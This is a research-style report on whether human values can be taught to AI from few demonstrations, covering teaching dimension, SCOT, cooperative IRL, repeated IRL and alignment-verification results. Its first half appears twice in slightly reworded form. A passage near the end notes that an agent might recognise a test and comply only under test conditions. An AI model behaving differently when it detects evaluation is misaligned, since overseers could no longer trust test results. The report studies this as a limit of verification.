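# Can human values be conveyed to AI with little data? What teaching-dimension results do and do not show

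## Why can a handful of demonstrations be enough in the theory?

The teaching dimension of a set of candidates is the number of well-chosen examples that a teacher needs to single out the hardest-to-teach candidate. If the candidates are possible human values and that number is small, people might be able to convey their values to an AI system with little data. The theoretical case for this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches a teacher act and infers a reward function, a rule for scoring states, that would make those actions the best ones available. The reward function serves as a formal stand-in for the teacher's values. Most of this work assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that each state's score is a weighted sum of a few features the learner can already read, such as the colour of a grid cell. It also assumes that the learner knows which actions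 are possible and where they lead. The learner therefore has to infer only the weights, and a few well-chosen demonstrations can be enough for that.

### One action, several inequalities

Suppose the teacher takes action a in state s. Add up the features that the teacher can expect to meet from there on, counting each later step a little less than the one before (by a factor γ, such as 0.9), and write μ(s,a) for the list of totals. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of the totals, w·μ(s,a), where w is the list of weights. Now do the sum again for some action b that the teacher passed over, letting the teacher carry on as usual afterwards. A teacher who acts optimally never passes over something better. Hence, for every b,

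w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

With four possible moves, one demonstrated move gives three inequalities, and a walk of ten moves gives thirty. A stated preference between two walks gives just one. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback on a small grid with two features. A single demonstrated walk left only a narrow wedge of possible weights, and further walks changed it little. It took 15 to 20 preferences to get a wedge about as thin.

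Each inequality rules out the weight lists on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no inequality, so the remaining lists form a cone with its tip at the origin (in two dimensions, a wedge). The cone for the teacher's whole policy, the rule for what to do in every state, contains exactly the rewards under which that policy is optimal. This cone is the behavioural equivalence class, and the teacher aims to lead the learner to a reward inside it. The learner cannot recover the exact weights, because any given policy is optimal under infinitely many rewards.

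Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a grid with two rows of three cells. The top-left cell is the exit, the cell beside it is grey, and the others are white. From the top-right corner, the teacher avoids the grey cell by going down, left, left again and up to the exit. This path covers five cells, including the first and last, while the direct path through the grey cell covers three. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the long path has a discounted total of 4.095 on white and 0 on grey, and the short path has 1.81 on white and 0.9 on grey. If w₀ is the reward weight on white and w₁ the weight on grey, the teacher's choice implies 4.095w₀ ≥ 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁, which reduces to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The teacher also exits when it could have bumped into a wall and stayed a turn longer, which implies w₀ ≤ 0. White cells therefore have zero or negative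 reward, and the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one.

The policy generates fifteen inequalities, because there are five cells to move from and three rejected moves in each. The two above imply all the others. This much redundancy is normal, because many states involve the same trade-off in a weaker form, and it is the main reason a few demonstrations can convey as much as a whole policy.

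The choice of demonstrations matters a great deal. Brown and Niekum also show an equally correct walk from which the learner can conclude only that neither colour earns anything and that grey is no better than white. These conclusions are consistent with a reward that penalises both colours equally, and an agent with that reward, starting in the top-right corner, would go straight through the grey cell. If the teacher had started in the top-right corner, that one walk would have produced the entire wedge.

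### Choosing what to show

Cakmak and Lopes (2012) gave the first algorithm for picking such walks, in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. It draws weight lists at random from a box, counts the share that satisfy every inequality so far, and adds the walk that reduces that share most. Their maps had three features. When there was one goal, a single walk was enough, and the algorithm started it where two routes were of nearly equal worth. When there were two goals, it showed more than one walk, since a single walk towards one goal could equally reflect a dislike of the other. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many walks to do as well on the one-goal tasks and about 8 times as many on the two-goal tasks. All the walks were optimal behaviour, so the difference came entirely from where they began.

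Brown and Niekum found that estimating the volume is the weak point. It is hard in many dimensions, and it fails when two actions are equally good. If the teacher shows both, the learner gets two opposite inequalities, which together confine the weights to a flat slice. The slice has zero volume, so the algorithm stops even though almost everything about the reward is still undetermined.

Their replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), never measures a volume. It runs as follows.

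1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy from the true reward.
2. Compute the expected feature totals for every state and action under that policy, which takes one system of linear equations.
3. Write down all the inequalities that define the equivalence class.
4. Discard the redundant ones. To test an inequality, set it aside and use a linear program (a standard optimisation method for constraints of this kind) to check whether the others still force it. If they do, drop it.
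5. Follow the policy from each possible starting state to get candidate demonstrations, and record which of the surviving inequalities each candidate yields.
6. Pick the candidate that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

The last step is a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest of many overlapping sets that together contain everything. In a finite grid the procedure always ends, at the latest when it has gone through every optimal action.

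### How good is the guarantee?

Brown and Niekum state that, for teachers who make no mistakes and three common families of learner, SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, about 63%, to the smallest set of demonstrations. But that factor applies to a related problem, in which the number of demonstrations is fixed in advance and the goal is to cover as many inequalities as possible. With five demonstrations, for example, greedy selection covers at least 63% of the inequalities that the best five would cover. Cakmak and Lopes's bound is of this type, since it concerns how much uncertainty a given number of demonstrations removes. SCOT has to cover every inequality and tries to do so with few demonstrations, and the standard bound for greedy selection on that problem is logarithmic. If the most informative candidate covers n inequalities, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times as large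 as the smallest one, a sum that grows like the logarithm of n.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the logarithmic form for a related learner that copies a policy directly without inferring a reward. It also proves that finding the true minimum for such learners is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely. In practice, the gap between the greedy set and the minimum is small. If a demonstration is a single move on a grid with four directions, n is at most 3 and the greedy set is at most 1.83 times the minimum size.

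The proof does not address a second gap. SCOT's inequalities depend on what the teacher would do after the demonstrated step, but the learners in the theorem don't have that information. They work out the best continuation under each candidate reward instead, so they can disagree with SCOT about which rewards fit the step. In the white-and-grey grid, SCOT derives both decisive inequalities from the first step down from the top-right corner. Yet that step also fits a reward of +1 for white and 0 for grey, because an agent with this reward would want to stay on white cells forever, and moving down is an optimal way to start. Only the rest of the walk, which ends at the exit, excludes this reward. The learner may therefore need somewhat more data than SCOT calculates, though the difference looks slight in the simulations below, where the demonstrations are single steps.

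The size of the smallest set depends on the shape of the cone. With two features, a cone has two edges, as in a game that Bharti and colleagues describe. The game has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges and, in a tie, the rightmost. Two demonstrated choices teach the rule for all 15,624 possible boards. In one, the best diamond is in the first slot and a diamond with one edge fewer is in the last, which shows that an extra edge outweighs five places to the right. The other demonstrates the choice in a tie.

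With three or more features, however, a cone can have any number of faces, so having few features does not guarantee that a few demonstrations will be enough. In a second game by the same authors, state number s contributes a ring of s inequalities, and the teacher has to show every state whose number does not divide another state's number. If the states are numbered 2 to 44, the teacher needs 22 demonstrated choices to teach three weights.

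### What the simulations found

Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random 9×9 grids, with eight possible features and one of them active in each cell. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one cell and the right move from it. The learner inferred the most likely reward from these pairs, and Brown and Niekum compared its behaviour with the optimal policy. Regret in the table, which they call policy loss, is the value lost under the true reward when the learner acts on the reward it inferred. The volume method is Cakmak and Lopes's, run with different numbers of random samples.

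| Method | Pairs shown | Regret | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume method, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 1 s |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12 s |
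| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |

The volume method used few demonstrations because it stopped too early, which left the learner wrong in a fifth to a third of cells. SCOT's 17 pairs were enough. SCOT's cover is at most 1.83 times the size of the smallest one, so the smallest can't have been much below nine pairs. Removing redundant inequalities cut the set of inequalities to about a quarter of its size with no real loss.

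I would not call 17 pairs a handful when the grid has 81 cells, since about one cell in five had to appear in the lesson.

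## Why can a handful of demonstrations be enough in the theory?

The theoretical case comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches a teacher act and infers a reward function, a rule for scoring states, that would make those actions the best ones available. Most of this work assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that a state's score is a weighted sum of a few features the learner can already read, such as the colour of a grid cell. It also assumes that the learner knows which actions are possible and where they lead. The demonstrations therefore only have to convey the weights, and a few well-chosen ones can be enough.

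### One action, several inequalities

Suppose the teacher takes action a in state s. Add up the features that the teacher can expect to meet from there on, counting each later step a little less than the one before (by a factor γ, such as 0.9), and write μ(s,a) for the list of totals. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of the totals, w·μ(s,a), where w is the list of weights. Now do the sum again for some action b that the teacher passed over, letting the teacher carry on as usual afterwards. A teacher who acts optimally never passes over something better. Hence, for every b,

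w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

With four possible moves, one demonstrated move gives three inequalities, and a walk of ten moves gives thirty. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with other kinds of feedback on a small grid with two features. One demonstrated walk left only a narrow wedge of possible weights, and further walks changed it little. A stated preference between two walks gives only one inequality, and it took 15 to 20 preferences to get a wedge about as thin.

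Each inequality keeps the weight lists on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no inequality, so the lists that satisfy every inequality form a cone with its tip at the origin, which is a wedge in two dimensions. The cone for the teacher's whole policy, the rule for what to do in every state, contains exactly the rewards under which that policy is optimal. This cone is the behavioural equivalence class, and the teacher aims to lead the learner to a reward inside it. Recovering the exact weights is impossible because infinitely many rewards explain any given policy.

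Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a grid of six cells, two rows of three. The top-left cell is the exit, the cell beside it is grey, and the others are white. From the top-right corner, the teacher avoids the grey cell by going down, left, left again and up to the exit. This route has five cells, counting the first and last, while the direct route through the grey cell has three. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the long route has a discounted total of 4.095 on white and nothing on grey, and the short route has 1.81 on white and 0.9 on grey. The teacher's choice of the long route therefore implies 4.095w₀ ≥ 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁, where w₀ is the weight on white and w₁ the weight on grey. This reduces to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. A second inequality, w₀ ≤ 0, follows because the teacher leaves when it could have bumped into a wall and stayed a turn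 longer. Together, the inequalities mean that the reward for a white cell is zero or negative, and the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one.

The policy generates fifteen inequalities, one for each of the three rejected moves in each of the five cells. The two above imply all the others. This much redundancy is normal because many states involve the same trade-off in a weaker form, and it is the main reason a few demonstrations can convey as much as the whole policy.

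The choice of demonstrations matters a great deal. Brown and Niekum also show an equally correct walk from which the learner can conclude only that neither colour has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white. This leaves open a reward that penalises both colours equally, and an agent with that reward, starting in the top-right corner, would go straight through the grey cell. A walk that starts in the top-right corner produces the entire wedge by itself.

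### Choosing what to show

Cakmak and Lopes (2012) gave the first algorithm for picking such walks in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. It draws weight lists at random from a box to estimate the volume that satisfies every inequality so far, then adds whichever walk shrinks that volume most. On their maps, which had three features, a single walk was enough when there was one goal, and the algorithm started it where two routes were nearly equal in worth. With two goals it showed more than one walk, since a single walk towards one goal could equally reflect a dislike of the other. When the starting points were random, the learner needed about 16 times as many walks to do as well on the one-goal tasks and about 8 times as many on the two-goal tasks. The chosen and random-start walks were all optimal and differed only in where they began.

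Brown and Niekum found that the algorithm's weak point is estimating the volume, which is hard in many dimensions and fails when two actions are equally good. If the teacher shows both actions, the learner gets two opposite inequalities, which together confine the weights to a flat slice with zero volume. The algorithm then stops, even if almost everything about the reward is still undetermined.

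Their replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), never measures a volume. It runs as follows.

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy from the true reward.
2. Compute the expected feature totals for every state and action under that policy, which takes one system of linear equations.
3. Write down all the inequalities that define the equivalence class.
4. Discard the redundant ones. To test an inequality, set it aside and use a linear program (a standard optimisation method for constraints of this kind) to check whether the others still force it. If they do, drop it.
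5. Follow the policy from each possible starting state to get candidate demonstrations, and record which of the surviving inequalities each candidate yields.
6. Pick the candidate that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

The last step is a set-cover problem, which means finding the fewest of many overlapping sets that together contain every element. In a finite grid, the procedure always ends, at the latest after it has gone through every optimal action.

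### How good is the guarantee?

SCOT has to cover every inequality with as few demonstrations as it can. If the most informative candidate covers n inequalities, the standard result for greedy picking is that the chosen set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times as large as the smallest one, a sum that grows like the logarithm of n. Brown and Niekum instead state that, for teachers who make no mistakes and for three common families of learner, SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, about 63%, to the smallest set of demonstrations. That factor applies to a related problem, in which the number of demonstrations is fixed in advance and the goal is to cover as many inequalities as possible. With five demonstrations, for example, greedy picking covers at least 63% of what the best five would. The bound that Cakmak and Lopes give is of this type, since it concerns how much uncertainty a given number of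 demonstrations removes.

Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, use the logarithmic form for a related learner that copies a policy directly without inferring a reward. They also prove that finding the true minimum for such learners is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely. In practice, the gap between the greedy set and the minimum is small. If a demonstration is a single move on a grid with four directions, n is at most 3 and the greedy set is at most 1.83 times the minimum size.

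The proof leaves a second gap unaddressed. SCOT's inequalities include what the teacher would do after the demonstrated step, but the learners in the theorem don't have that information. They instead work out the best continuation under each candidate reward, so the two tests can disagree. In the white-and-grey grid, SCOT derives both decisive inequalities from the first step down from the top-right corner. Yet that step also fits a reward of +1 for white and 0 for grey, because an agent with this reward would want to roam the white cells forever, and going down is as good a way to begin as any. Only the rest of the walk, which ends at the exit, rules this reward out. A learner may therefore need somewhat more than SCOT provides, though the difference looks small in the simulations below, where the demonstrations are single steps.

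The size of the smallest set depends on the shape of the cone. With two features, a cone has at most two edges. In an example from Bharti and colleagues, a game has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges and, in a tie, the rightmost. Two demonstrated choices teach this rule for all 15,624 possible boards. In one, the best diamond is in the first slot and a diamond with one edge fewer is in the last, which shows that an extra edge outweighs five places to the right. The other is a tie, which shows that the rightmost diamond is preferred when the edges are equal.

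With three or more features, however, a cone can have any number of faces. In a second game by the same authors, state number s contributes a ring of s inequalities, and the teacher has to show every state whose number does not divide another state's number. With states numbered 2 to 44, the teacher needs 22 demonstrated choices to teach three weights, so having few features does not by itself mean that a few demonstrations will be enough.

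### What the simulations found

Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random 9×9 grids, where each cell had one of eight possible features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one cell and the right move from it. The learner inferred the most likely reward from these pairs, and Brown and Niekum compared its behaviour with the optimal policy. Regret in the table, which they call policy loss, is the value lost under the true reward when the learner acts on the reward it inferred. The volume method is the 2012 algorithm, run with different numbers of random samples.

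| Method | Pairs shown | Regret | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume method, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 1 s |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12 s |
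| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |

The volume method used few demonstrations because it stopped too early, which left the learner wrong in a fifth to a third of cells. SCOT's 17 pairs were enough, and since its set is at most 1.83 times the size of the smallest cover, the smallest cover can't have averaged much below nine. Dropping the redundant inequalities cut the set to about a quarter of its size with no real loss.

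It is debatable whether 17 pairs count as a handful, since the grid has 81 cells and about one in five had to appear in the lesson. In the last row, twenty random draws, which come to 17.7 different pairs on average, left 10% of actions wrong, but the regret was only 0.015, far below anything the volume method achieved. A teacher who picked at random could therefore get most of the value, and the algorithm's advantage was in correcting the remaining mistakes. These figures are averages over random rewards, so the teaching dimension in the strict sense, the number of examples needed for the hardest-to-teach reward, could be higher.

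An alternative to a good teacher is a learner that asks good questions. Brown and Niekum tested several such learners on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features. Each learner chose a cell and then saw an optimal 20-step walk from it, so one demonstration here means one walk. One learner asked about the cell where it was least sure of the right action, another about the walk it expected to change its beliefs most, and a third about the cell where its current best guess risked the largest loss. All did about equally well on the first few questions. Later, the learner that used uncertainty about actions did no better than random questions, while the one that used risk did nearly as well as the sequence SCOT would have shown.

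That is encouraging for the efficient-teaching case, because a learner of this kind needs a teacher who answers correctly but not one who plans the lesson. The authors treat the length of the SCOT sequence as a lower bound on the number of questions, though only an approximate one, since a greedy set can be larger than the smallest set. They also built a learner that assumes its teacher chose the examples well and learns more from each one.

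### Rewards on the edge

The argument so far treats every reward in the cone as a success. Brown and Niekum excluded constant rewards, such as zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Value Alignment Verification* that this is not enough. If white is worth 0 and grey −1 in the white-and-grey grid, the reward satisfies both inequalities and is not constant, but it gives the agent no reason to reach the exit. The teacher's policy is optimal under this reward, but so is wandering on white for ever, which is bad by the teacher's own reward. The same problem arises at the other edge of the wedge, where the penalty for grey is exactly 2.539 times the penalty for white and the agent is indifferent between the long way and the short cut.

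Replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" fixes the problem. Brown and colleagues prove that if the learner's reward makes every optimal action strictly better than every suboptimal one, then anything the learner might do is also optimal under the human's reward. Bharti and colleagues build the same strict requirement into their learner.

This probably changes the counts very little. The edge of a cone that has any thickness takes up no volume, so a learner that samples or averages over the surviving rewards will almost never end up with a reward on the edge. A learner that solves a linear program might, because such solutions tend to be at corners. The strict version also requires knowing which of the actions not taken are worse than the chosen one and which are equally good, and a single demonstration can't show this.

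### Acting well and teaching well

In all these results, the teacher behaves optimally and chooses only where to begin. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) drop that restriction in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They model the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

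In the paper's example, a human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who maximises immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the human loses 0.02 but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human maximising immediate reward would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

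The formal claim is only that in some games of this kind, the human's best reply to a robot that expects expert behaviour is not expert behaviour. A simulation supports it, using a grid with 3 or 10 features, 500 random rewards, and a robot with a standard inference method. Instructive demonstrations did better than expert ones on every measure, including regret. The expert walks to the best spot and stays there, while the instructive teacher also visits the other good areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way.

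A teacher who is free to act suboptimally can convey more in one demonstration than SCOT allows. But SCOT's inequalities hold only if the teacher acts optimally, so a learner that assumes an instructive detour is optimal will infer a false inequality. This is harmless in the office example, where the robot believes θ is 0.5 and does the right thing, but nothing guarantees that in general. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, also points out that for complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to do the task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns.

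### Does anyone say this about human values?

None of the papers discussed here concludes that human values could be conveyed with little data. Cakmak and Lopes claim that well-chosen walks teach navigation preferences faster than random ones. Brown and Niekum claim that, for a given environment and known features, one can efficiently find a small set of demonstrations that teaches the right behaviour. They propose using the size of that set to rank benchmark tasks by difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write about aligning machines with human values, but their theorem concerns what a good teacher does and does not give the number of examples needed.

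Brown and colleagues come closest to the wording of this report's question, using the phrase "human's values" throughout, and they show that very short tests can verify alignment. They define values as a reward function, and they say their biggest assumption is that this function is a weighted sum of features the human and the robot share. They give reasons to think this assumption is less strict than it sounds: a neural network can learn the features, and a robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing and ask for it. Applying these theorems to human values in the ordinary sense still requires assuming that those values take this form and that the teacher knows the weights.

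## What does a count of demonstrations leave out?

A count of demonstrations treats a single move, a twenty-step walk and a complete policy as one demonstration each. The 17 demonstrations in Brown and Niekum's grids were single moves. Other small numbers, such as the ten demonstrations used to learn a reward or the two queries used to verify an agent, count complete policies, and one policy can hold a million decisions. Comparing these numbers requires knowing how much information each demonstration holds and how much work it takes to produce.

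### A lower limit from counting

Suppose that the teacher may have to convey any one of N behaviours, and that each demonstration is one of m possible demonstrations. Different behaviours require different lessons, because a learner that gets the same lesson for both cannot tell which one the teacher meant. There are mᵏ possible lessons of k demonstrations, so mᵏ has to be at least N. (Shorter lessons add no possibilities, since the teacher can pad them by repeating a demonstration.) Taking logarithms gives

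k ≥ log N / log m.

With logarithms to base 2, log N is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out the behaviour, and log m is the most that one demonstration can supply. The limit holds for every teacher and learner. A small k can therefore mean that there are few behaviours to tell apart, or that each demonstration can supply many answers.

In the diamond game of Bharti and colleagues, a demonstration is a board together with the slot the player takes. There are 75,000 such combinations, so each demonstration can hold about 16 yes-or-no answers, and two could in principle separate 5.6 billion rules. In Brown and Niekum's grids, a demonstration is one of 81 cells with one of four moves. That gives 324 possibilities, or a little over 8 answers per demonstration, so the 17 cell-and-move pairs hold at most about 142. If the teacher shows walks instead, the number of answers each demonstration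 can hold (log m) grows roughly in proportion to the length of the walk, and the lower limit on the number of walks falls accordingly.

In *The teaching size*, Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019) study a learner that sees examples of a program's input and output and picks the shortest program that fits them. They prove that some programs need only one example, but that this example can be arbitrarily long. One such program prints the same very long text for every input. They propose measuring the teaching set, meaning the examples that leave the learner with only the intended program, by its total length in bits, which they call the teaching size.

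They also tested the idea on a language with seven instructions, trying example sets in order of length. Sets of at most seven characters were enough to teach 5,062 programs, but only 663 of those sets consisted of a single example. Some programs cannot be taught with one example. A program that moves the first character of a string to the end needs two, because any single example also fits a shorter program that drops the first character and always adds the same one at the end.

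They found that the example sets were usually shorter than the programs being taught, so a small teaching set can be small in bits too, which favours teaching by example. But the teacher must know that the learner prefers short programs and be able to run the learner's search. To compile the 5,062 lessons, the teacher ran that search on 17,252 example sets. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) allows for such work by defining the best lesson as the one that takes the least "effort", and the number of examples is only one way to measure effort.

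### Ten demonstrations, ten million answers

The smallest counts for learning a whole reward come from Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They split the human's reward into a part that changes with the task and a part that stays the same. A driver parallel parking wants to get into the space, which is easy to specify, and to avoid boxing in the neighbouring cars, which is easy to leave out. The constant part gives each state a hidden number between −1 and 1, except one reference state, which is set to 0. The human cannot state these numbers but can show the best policy for any task.

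Amin and colleagues prove that a learner who may choose the tasks can find every hidden number to within ε after O(log 1/ε) demonstrations. In each task, the human can stay in any state for good or move from it to the reference state, which has no exit. The learner also adds a known bonus or penalty to each state. The hidden number plus the bonus is at least zero if the human stays and at most zero if the human leaves. The learner then chooses the next bonus to split the remaining range in half, which amounts to a binary search on all the states at once.

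The range for each state is 2 wide at the start and halves with each demonstration, so after k demonstrations the midpoint is off by at most 1/2ᵏ. To reach ε = 1/1024, the learner needs ten demonstrations, however many states there are. With a million states besides the reference one, each demonstration holds a million yes-or-no answers, and ten hold ten million. A person giving one answer per second without a break would need about 116 days. The counting bound is also ten demonstrations, because each state has 1,024 values to tell apart, which makes log N ten million, while log m is one million. No method that uses tasks with two actions per state could do it in fewer.

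### When the learner cannot choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues also study tasks that arrive in any order, including the worst possible order. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the human counts a mistake and demonstrates the right policy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible rewards that contains the true one, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake gives an inequality that cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains.

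The new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller than the old one, by about 4% with ten unknowns. The proof therefore allows up to 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). Here d is the number of unknowns, which is the number of states excluding the reference state or, if the reward is linear, the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes. With a million states and ε = 1/1024, it is about 30 trillion, compared with ten demonstrations when the learner chooses.

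That is an upper limit, and the true number may be far lower, but much of the gap is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can choose a sequence of tasks that forces any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Each task concerns a single state, with a bonus that gives the learner an even chance of choosing wrongly. Each demonstration then provides only one yes-or-no answer instead of a million. The learner still needs about ten million answers and guesses half of them correctly, so it makes roughly five million mistakes.

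The guarantee also becomes weaker, because the learner may never identify the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing about other tasks. The human has the extra work of checking each policy and noticing when it falls short.

These limits still assume that the human effectively shows a complete policy. Amin and colleagues also consider a human who shows one walk per mistake, starting from the state where the learner went wrong. A single walk can be unrepresentative when actions have random effects, so the learner collects a batch of walks before it updates. Their formula gives a batch of about 3,500 mistakes for ten states, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows how much the count depends on whether a demonstration is a complete policy or a single walk.

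A count of mistakes also leaves out how serious they are. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the example of a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the senior doctor chose. Each patient adds a demonstration, but Cai and colleagues prove that the total loss, measured by the senior doctor's criterion, stays below a fixed multiple of d, the number of attributes that describe a treatment, however many patients come. The resident never has to work out that criterion exactly. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) improves the expected total loss to the order of √d and proves that no method can achieve a lower order.

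A limit on total loss also limits the number of mistakes, since if the total is at most C, at most C/ε mistakes can each have a loss above ε. As ε shrinks, that number grows like 1/ε, much faster than the logarithmic bound from Amin and colleagues, so their result is stronger for limiting mistakes at a very strict tolerance. The newer results are stronger for limiting total harm, because the older setting doesn't count losses just under ε as mistakes, and these can add up indefinitely.

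### Checking an agent takes less than teaching it

Finding an unknown number between 1 and 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no questions. Checking that it is 512 takes two, by asking whether it is above 511 and whether it is below 513. Brown and colleagues use the same idea to test whether an agent's reward matches a human's. A teacher gives the agent examples with their answers, whereas a tester, who already knows the right answers, asks the agent for its own.

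They prove that two queries are enough to verify a rational agent, meaning one that always acts optimally for some reward, to within a chosen regret ε. This holds across infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward. The tester rescales the reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and builds two environments. In both, each state in between offers a choice between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. In one environment, the tester sets this probability slightly below the state's worth, so an agent with the right reward should always stay. In the other, the tester sets it slightly above, so the agent should always gamble. An agent that does both must value every state almost exactly as the human does.

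A query here is the agent's complete policy in a purpose-built environment, so with a million states, the two queries hold about two million answers. The queries also require precision, because the margin above and below each state's worth is ε(1 − γ)/2, or 0.005 if ε is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Brown and colleagues state the theorem for environments with different discount factors, but the margin depends on γ, so the tester has to build the test for the largest γ that could occur. The proof does not cover an agent that values all states equally, which could pass by luck because it has no reason to prefer either action.

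Brown and colleagues also prove that without the strong assumption of rationality, no finite number of observed actions can verify alignment exactly, because an agent that acts at random always has some chance of getting every answer right. An agent might also recognise the test, which would be easy in a world made up only of gambles. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an agent's behaviour can depend on signs of being tested, passing a finite test shows only that its policy is one of those that comply under test conditions.

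The other strong assumption is that the tester can build any environment and knows the worth of every state. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, study a tester who instead draws requirements at random from a large collection. One requirement for a self-driving car might be a limit on collisions in hazardous situations. The tester needs on the order of 1/ε² tests to estimate, within ε, how much worse a system does on the whole collection than on the requirements used in its training. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 tests. No method can improve on the 1/ε² rate in the worst case.

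A less ambitious check requires less testing. By their formulas, if the system passes tests of 600 random requirements with 35 examples each, a tester can be 95% confident that it violates no more than 1% of the requirements by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check works for agents that are not rational, but the guarantee covers only the collection of requirements from which the tester draws.

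Brown and colleagues also tried verification in a driving simulator, with a simulated human whose reward the software could not see. The software asked the simulated human which of two drives it preferred and built a test from the answers. It removed duplicates, questions where the two drives were nearly equal in value, and questions whose answers followed from the others. One six-question test correctly classified every reward function as aligned or misaligned, but its questions were selected from 100 that the simulated human had answered. More answers improved the tests, though only slightly after the first 50.

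The researchers then ran a pilot with real human preferences, which they supplied themselves. To decide whether a reward was aligned, they looked at one drive that was optimal under it and judged whether the drive seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward that produces one good drive can still fail in situations the drive never reaches. The best accuracy was 72%, on a set they had tried to balance so that guessing would score about 50%. I would not read much into this figure in either direction, because the labels were unreliable.

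### What both sides must know in advance

A small count also depends on what the teacher and learner already share, including the dynamics, or what each action does. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* describes two learners that differ only in one action in one state, which always works for one learner but only sometimes works for the other. A demonstration of that action gives the two learners different inequalities, so a teacher who mistakes one learner for the other may teach the wrong thing.

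The teacher and learner also need the same features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that lacks some of the features on which the true reward depends. A policy can then look optimal to the learner and still be poor. They define the teaching risk, which measures how poor such a policy could be, and prove that the learner can find a near-optimal policy if the risk is low enough. Their teacher lowers the risk by giving the learner new features, a kind of teaching that a count of demonstrations does not include.

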